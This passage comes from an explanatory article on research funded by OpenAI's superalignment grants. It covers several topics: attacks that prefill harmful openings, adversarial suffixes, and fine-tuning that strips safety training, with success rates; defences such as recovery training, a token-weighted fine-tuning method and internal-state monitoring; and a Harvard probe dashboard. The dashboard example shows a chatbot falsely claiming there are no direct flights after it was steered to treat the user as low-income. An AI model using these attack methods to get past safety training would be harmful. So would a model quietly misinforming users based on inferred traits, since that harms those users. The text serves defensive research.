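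Qi and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they trained Llama on artificial examples of replies that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. When a reply was made to begin with five harmful tokens, the training reduced harmful answers from 42.1% to 2.8%, with little loss of general usefulness. It was less effective against attacks that use a computer search to find a misleading addition to the request. Their success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same set of requests.

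The other remedy keeps the first few tokens of a reply close to the original when someone fine-tunes the model later, while letting the rest change. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token in the new training data full weight. The Princeton method gives each token a weight of 2 ÷ (1 + r^β), where r is how many times likelier the token has become than it was in the original safety-trained model. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes likelier, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. A token that has become ten times as likely therefore has a weight of about 0.02 if it is one of those four, but 0.89 if it comes later in the reply.

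| Data used to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful replies, ordinary method | Harmful replies, Princeton method | Task score, ordinary method | Task score, Princeton method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | n/a | n/a |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K, a mathematics test | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

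Before any fine-tuning, 1.5% of Llama's replies were harmful, so the method prevented most of the damage, including the damage from harmless data such as dialogue summaries. It reduced performance most on mathematics, where Llama started at 25.5% and improved about a quarter less than it would have with ordinary fine-tuning. The possible safety benefit was also smallest there, because ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics had barely affected safety. Gemma's performance did not drop, with scores on GSM8K of 63.6% with the Princeton method and 63.3% without it.

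A company that lets customers fine-tune its models on its own servers could adopt this method, since it controls the training. The method would not protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker could use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

Later tests confirmed the problem but also showed the limits of the recovery training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave a newer Gemma model the first 500 tokens of a harmful reply and let it continue. With recovery training, the model refused to go on in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, compared with about 0% to 1% without it. The researchers concluded that the training only moves the point of failure deeper into the reply. The test was demanding, since the Princeton group had trained Llama on harmful openings of at most 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also counted a refusal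 only if a stock phrase such as "I cannot" appeared within the next 50 tokens, so they may have missed some replies that changed course using different words.

Their alternative checks the model's internal state at intervals, without changing its training, and stops the reply if that state indicates harmful content. This raised refusals to nearly 100%. They did not test the Princeton group's fine-tuning method. They also found the original weakness in much newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose refusals fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after a harmful opening of 25 tokens.

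Better ordering of the training data may also help. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three models on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, starting with the pairs each model could already tell apart easily. This cut harmful replies by 13.6 percentage points on requests unlike those in the training data, and extended the effect of safety training beyond the first few tokens. All three models had only eight or nine billion parameters, so the gain may not carry over to the largest models.

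### Reading what a chatbot has inferred about its user

The Harvard dashboard also reads a model's internal state. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a chatbot internally represents traits of its user. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the imaginary user had a particular age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these traits from the internal activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the trait.

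The dashboard was less accurate with real people. In a study with 19 participants, it was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average after six turns of conversation. Averaged over all turns, it was less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%). The participants were mostly students and researchers, so these figures may not hold for the wider public. The team did not check socioeconomic status against participants' own accounts.

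The probes' accuracy does not show that the chatbot uses this information, so the team also changed the chatbot's internal state to see whether its answers changed. They tested 30 questions for each trait, and GPT-4 judged that the answers shifted in the expected direction at least 93% of the time. Some of the changes were troubling. For example, when asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but it claimed there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low.

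The dashboard shows what a model has inferred about its user, whereas the lie detector OpenAI had asked for would show whether a model's statements match what it represents internally as true. Tools like the dashboard could still be useful. In the flights example, a user who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that it depended on a guess about their income.

### How much the grants caused

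Of the funded researchers' work, the theory of weak-to-strong generalization is the most likely to have come from the programme. Medvedev and colleagues acknowledge an "OpenAI superalignment grant" that supported Li and Arora. Their paper does part of what TTIC said Li and Arora planned to do, and it appeared in March 2025, 11 months after the award, so the grant could have paid for the work from the beginning. The US National Science Foundation and two defence research agencies also funded the authors.

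Someone else might well have proved something similar. Oliveira and Paquette cite about a dozen other theoretical papers on weak-to-strong generalization and closely related problems, nearly all of them published since OpenAI's experiment. Publishing the experiment may have done as much to draw theorists to the problem as the grants did. The funded work also had at least one indirect effect. Oliveira and Paquette, whose funders do not include OpenAI, thank Nathan Srebro, one of Medvedev's co-authors, for suggesting the topic.

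The case is weaker for the Princeton paper. It came out about two months after the first known awards and grew out of research that Qi had published in October 2023, before the programme existed. That earlier work showed that fine-tuning can undo safety training, and the 2024 paper reused its evaluation method and harmful examples. The experiments also did not need a large computing grant, since Qi and colleagues ran each one on a single machine with four graphics processors. OpenAI's money therefore probably did not prompt the research, though it may have supported later revisions.

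The Harvard project was also under way before the first payments were due in mid-April 2024. In their reference list, Chen and colleagues give 15 and 16 March as the dates they consulted the web pages for the software behind the dashboard. The project's other funders included Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.

Early papers are poor evidence of what the grants achieved, because the first to appear come from research that was already well advanced when the grants were awarded. Papers from 2025 and 2026 would be more informative, especially any by researchers who had not worked on alignment before. Even then, a funded researcher might have done the same work with someone else's money. The best test would be to compare recipients with applicants who narrowly missed out, but probably only OpenAI has the records to do it.
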